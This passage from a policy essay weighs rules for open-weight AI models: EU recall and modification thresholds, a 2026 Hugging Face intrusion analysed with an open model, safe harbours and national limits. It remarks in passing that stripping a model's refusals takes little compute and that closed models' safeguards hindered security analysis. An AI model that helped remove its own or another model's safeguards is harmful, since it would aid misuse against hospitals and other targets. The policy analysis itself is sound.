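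The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall can't retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so the power to demand better safeguards is most useful before the developer uploads the model. However, the Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's permission before uploading.

### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible

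A person who alters a model can take on the developer's duties under the Act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a model using more than one third of the computing power used to train the original becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to the changes.

For Greywater's model, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a travel company retrains the model on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore filtered knowledge. By the same rule of thumb, the retraining takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/22,000 of the amount that would make the company a provider. The threshold therefore spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork.

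Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing power that somebody who strips out Greywater's safeguards and uploads the result would be nowhere near the threshold. A university that spends months teaching the model Finnish might conceivably reach it. The rule therefore identifies who has built something substantially new but misses the small changes that matter most for misuse. Criminal law may cover some of the people who make those changes, but police would have to find them first.

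### Do defenders need open models?

The best recent evidence for keeping open models available comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered with this because the analysis required submitting real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Uren reports that Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

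Uren's newsletter mentions programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give trusted security firms special access to closed models. But these programmes serve top-tier firms and selected researchers, and a hospital that discovers an intruder in its network on a Saturday night can't wait for a provider to check its credentials.

Uren uses the episode to argue against a ban on open models, and it is a strong argument. It is a much weaker argument against requiring tests before release. A requirement to test GLM-5.2 for thirty days and report the results would have delayed the model without denying it to Hugging Face, unless the maximum score allowed for release had been very low. The model was useful that week because it was skilled with attack code and no provider supervised its use, and criminals want those same qualities.

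### Would restrictions mainly protect the largest companies?

Open models give small companies an alternative to buying from a few large providers, so those providers have an interest in limiting open models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Companies that oppose such limits have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that people use to run models privately.

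Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts the argument about competition and agrees with the industry's campaign that banning open models, foreign or domestic, would be a terrible idea. But it argues that open models should still be subject to duties to reduce risk, because their ordinary use poses foreseeable risks, as does the ordinary use of closed models. On this view, the US government went too far in exempting open-weight models from its voluntary review.

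The difficulty with legal requirements is their cost to small companies. A training-compute threshold like the EU's helps, because a company that can pay for 10²⁵ operations can usually pay for an evaluation as well. The threshold helps less as training becomes cheaper and small models become more capable.

Supporters of openness also point out that outside researchers scrutinize published weights. Giving selected researchers access before release would provide some of that scrutiny while the developer can still act on the findings, but far fewer people would take part.

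### A safe harbour for developers who test

Lawmakers could reward careful developers with a safe harbour instead of licensing releases. A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal claims if it has taken specified steps. For example, a law could shield a developer from liability for what strangers do with its published weights if the developer tested an altered copy, stayed below a public limit and disclosed the results.

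Greywater would qualify with the work it already does. Redpine could still publish, but a water company that suffered an attack could sue it. Small developers would gain certainty about how much testing is enough, which pledges don't offer. Lawmakers would have to update the steps often, because otherwise a company could follow a 2026 list in 2029 and still be protected against claims about attacks the list doesn't cover.

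The larger problem is that a safe harbour appeals only to developers who expect to be held liable. Investigators can rarely prove that a particular release caused a particular attack, so Redpine may judge that it faces little liability even without the safe harbour, and skip the tests. A safe harbour would work better alongside a penalty that doesn't depend on tracing harm to a release, such as a fine for publishing a highly capable model without any hazard evaluation.

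### Can one country's limits work?

Many opponents of restriction argue that limits in one country only push users to models from other countries. Events in June 2026 seem to support them. The day after Washington imposed its controls on Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Lawfare article treats these releases, and one from a Japanese laboratory, as deliberate responses to American policy.

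Z.ai is very unlikely to have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the controls could have affected only when it was released and how it was advertised. The model also didn't replace what Anthropic's customers had lost, because it was months behind the best closed models in hacking. It may have been an adequate substitute for a business that wanted reliable access to a good model, but it was not one for an attacker who wanted the strongest model.

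Whether a national limit reduces misuse depends on what other models are available. Suppose the best open model from abroad scores 50 on a test of hacking ability. If an American law stops Nvidia from publishing a model that scores 45, attackers lose almost nothing, while American hospitals and universities lose a model they might have preferred. If the law stops a model that scores 70, attackers have to wait until a foreign developer reaches 70 and decides to publish. With a gap of four to seven months, defenders could use that time to repair their systems. A limit aimed only at models well above the best existing open one would therefore do some good even if no other country copied it, but only by delaying attackers.

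A Just Security article on American technological power concedes that export controls may buy time, but argues that they can't determine who leads when developers on every continent adapt and share open models. If American companies stopped publishing open models altogether, foreign developers would build on Chinese ones, and whatever safeguards those models had or lacked would become the norm. This is a strong objection to a general ban but a fairly weak one to a limit that affects one or two releases a year.

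The claim also assumes that China will keep letting its companies publish whatever models they can make, but in 2026 its Commerce Ministry discussed barring some releases, proposed licences and began to register forthcoming models. Very few companies outside the United States and China can train a model near the frontier, so limits in those two countries would cover most of the releases that matter. The US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They have not agreed on any limit for open weights, and each would want to know that the other was complying with it. Compliance would be easier to check than under most arms agreements in one respect, because a forbidden release would be public on the internet, but by then it would be too late to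 stop it.
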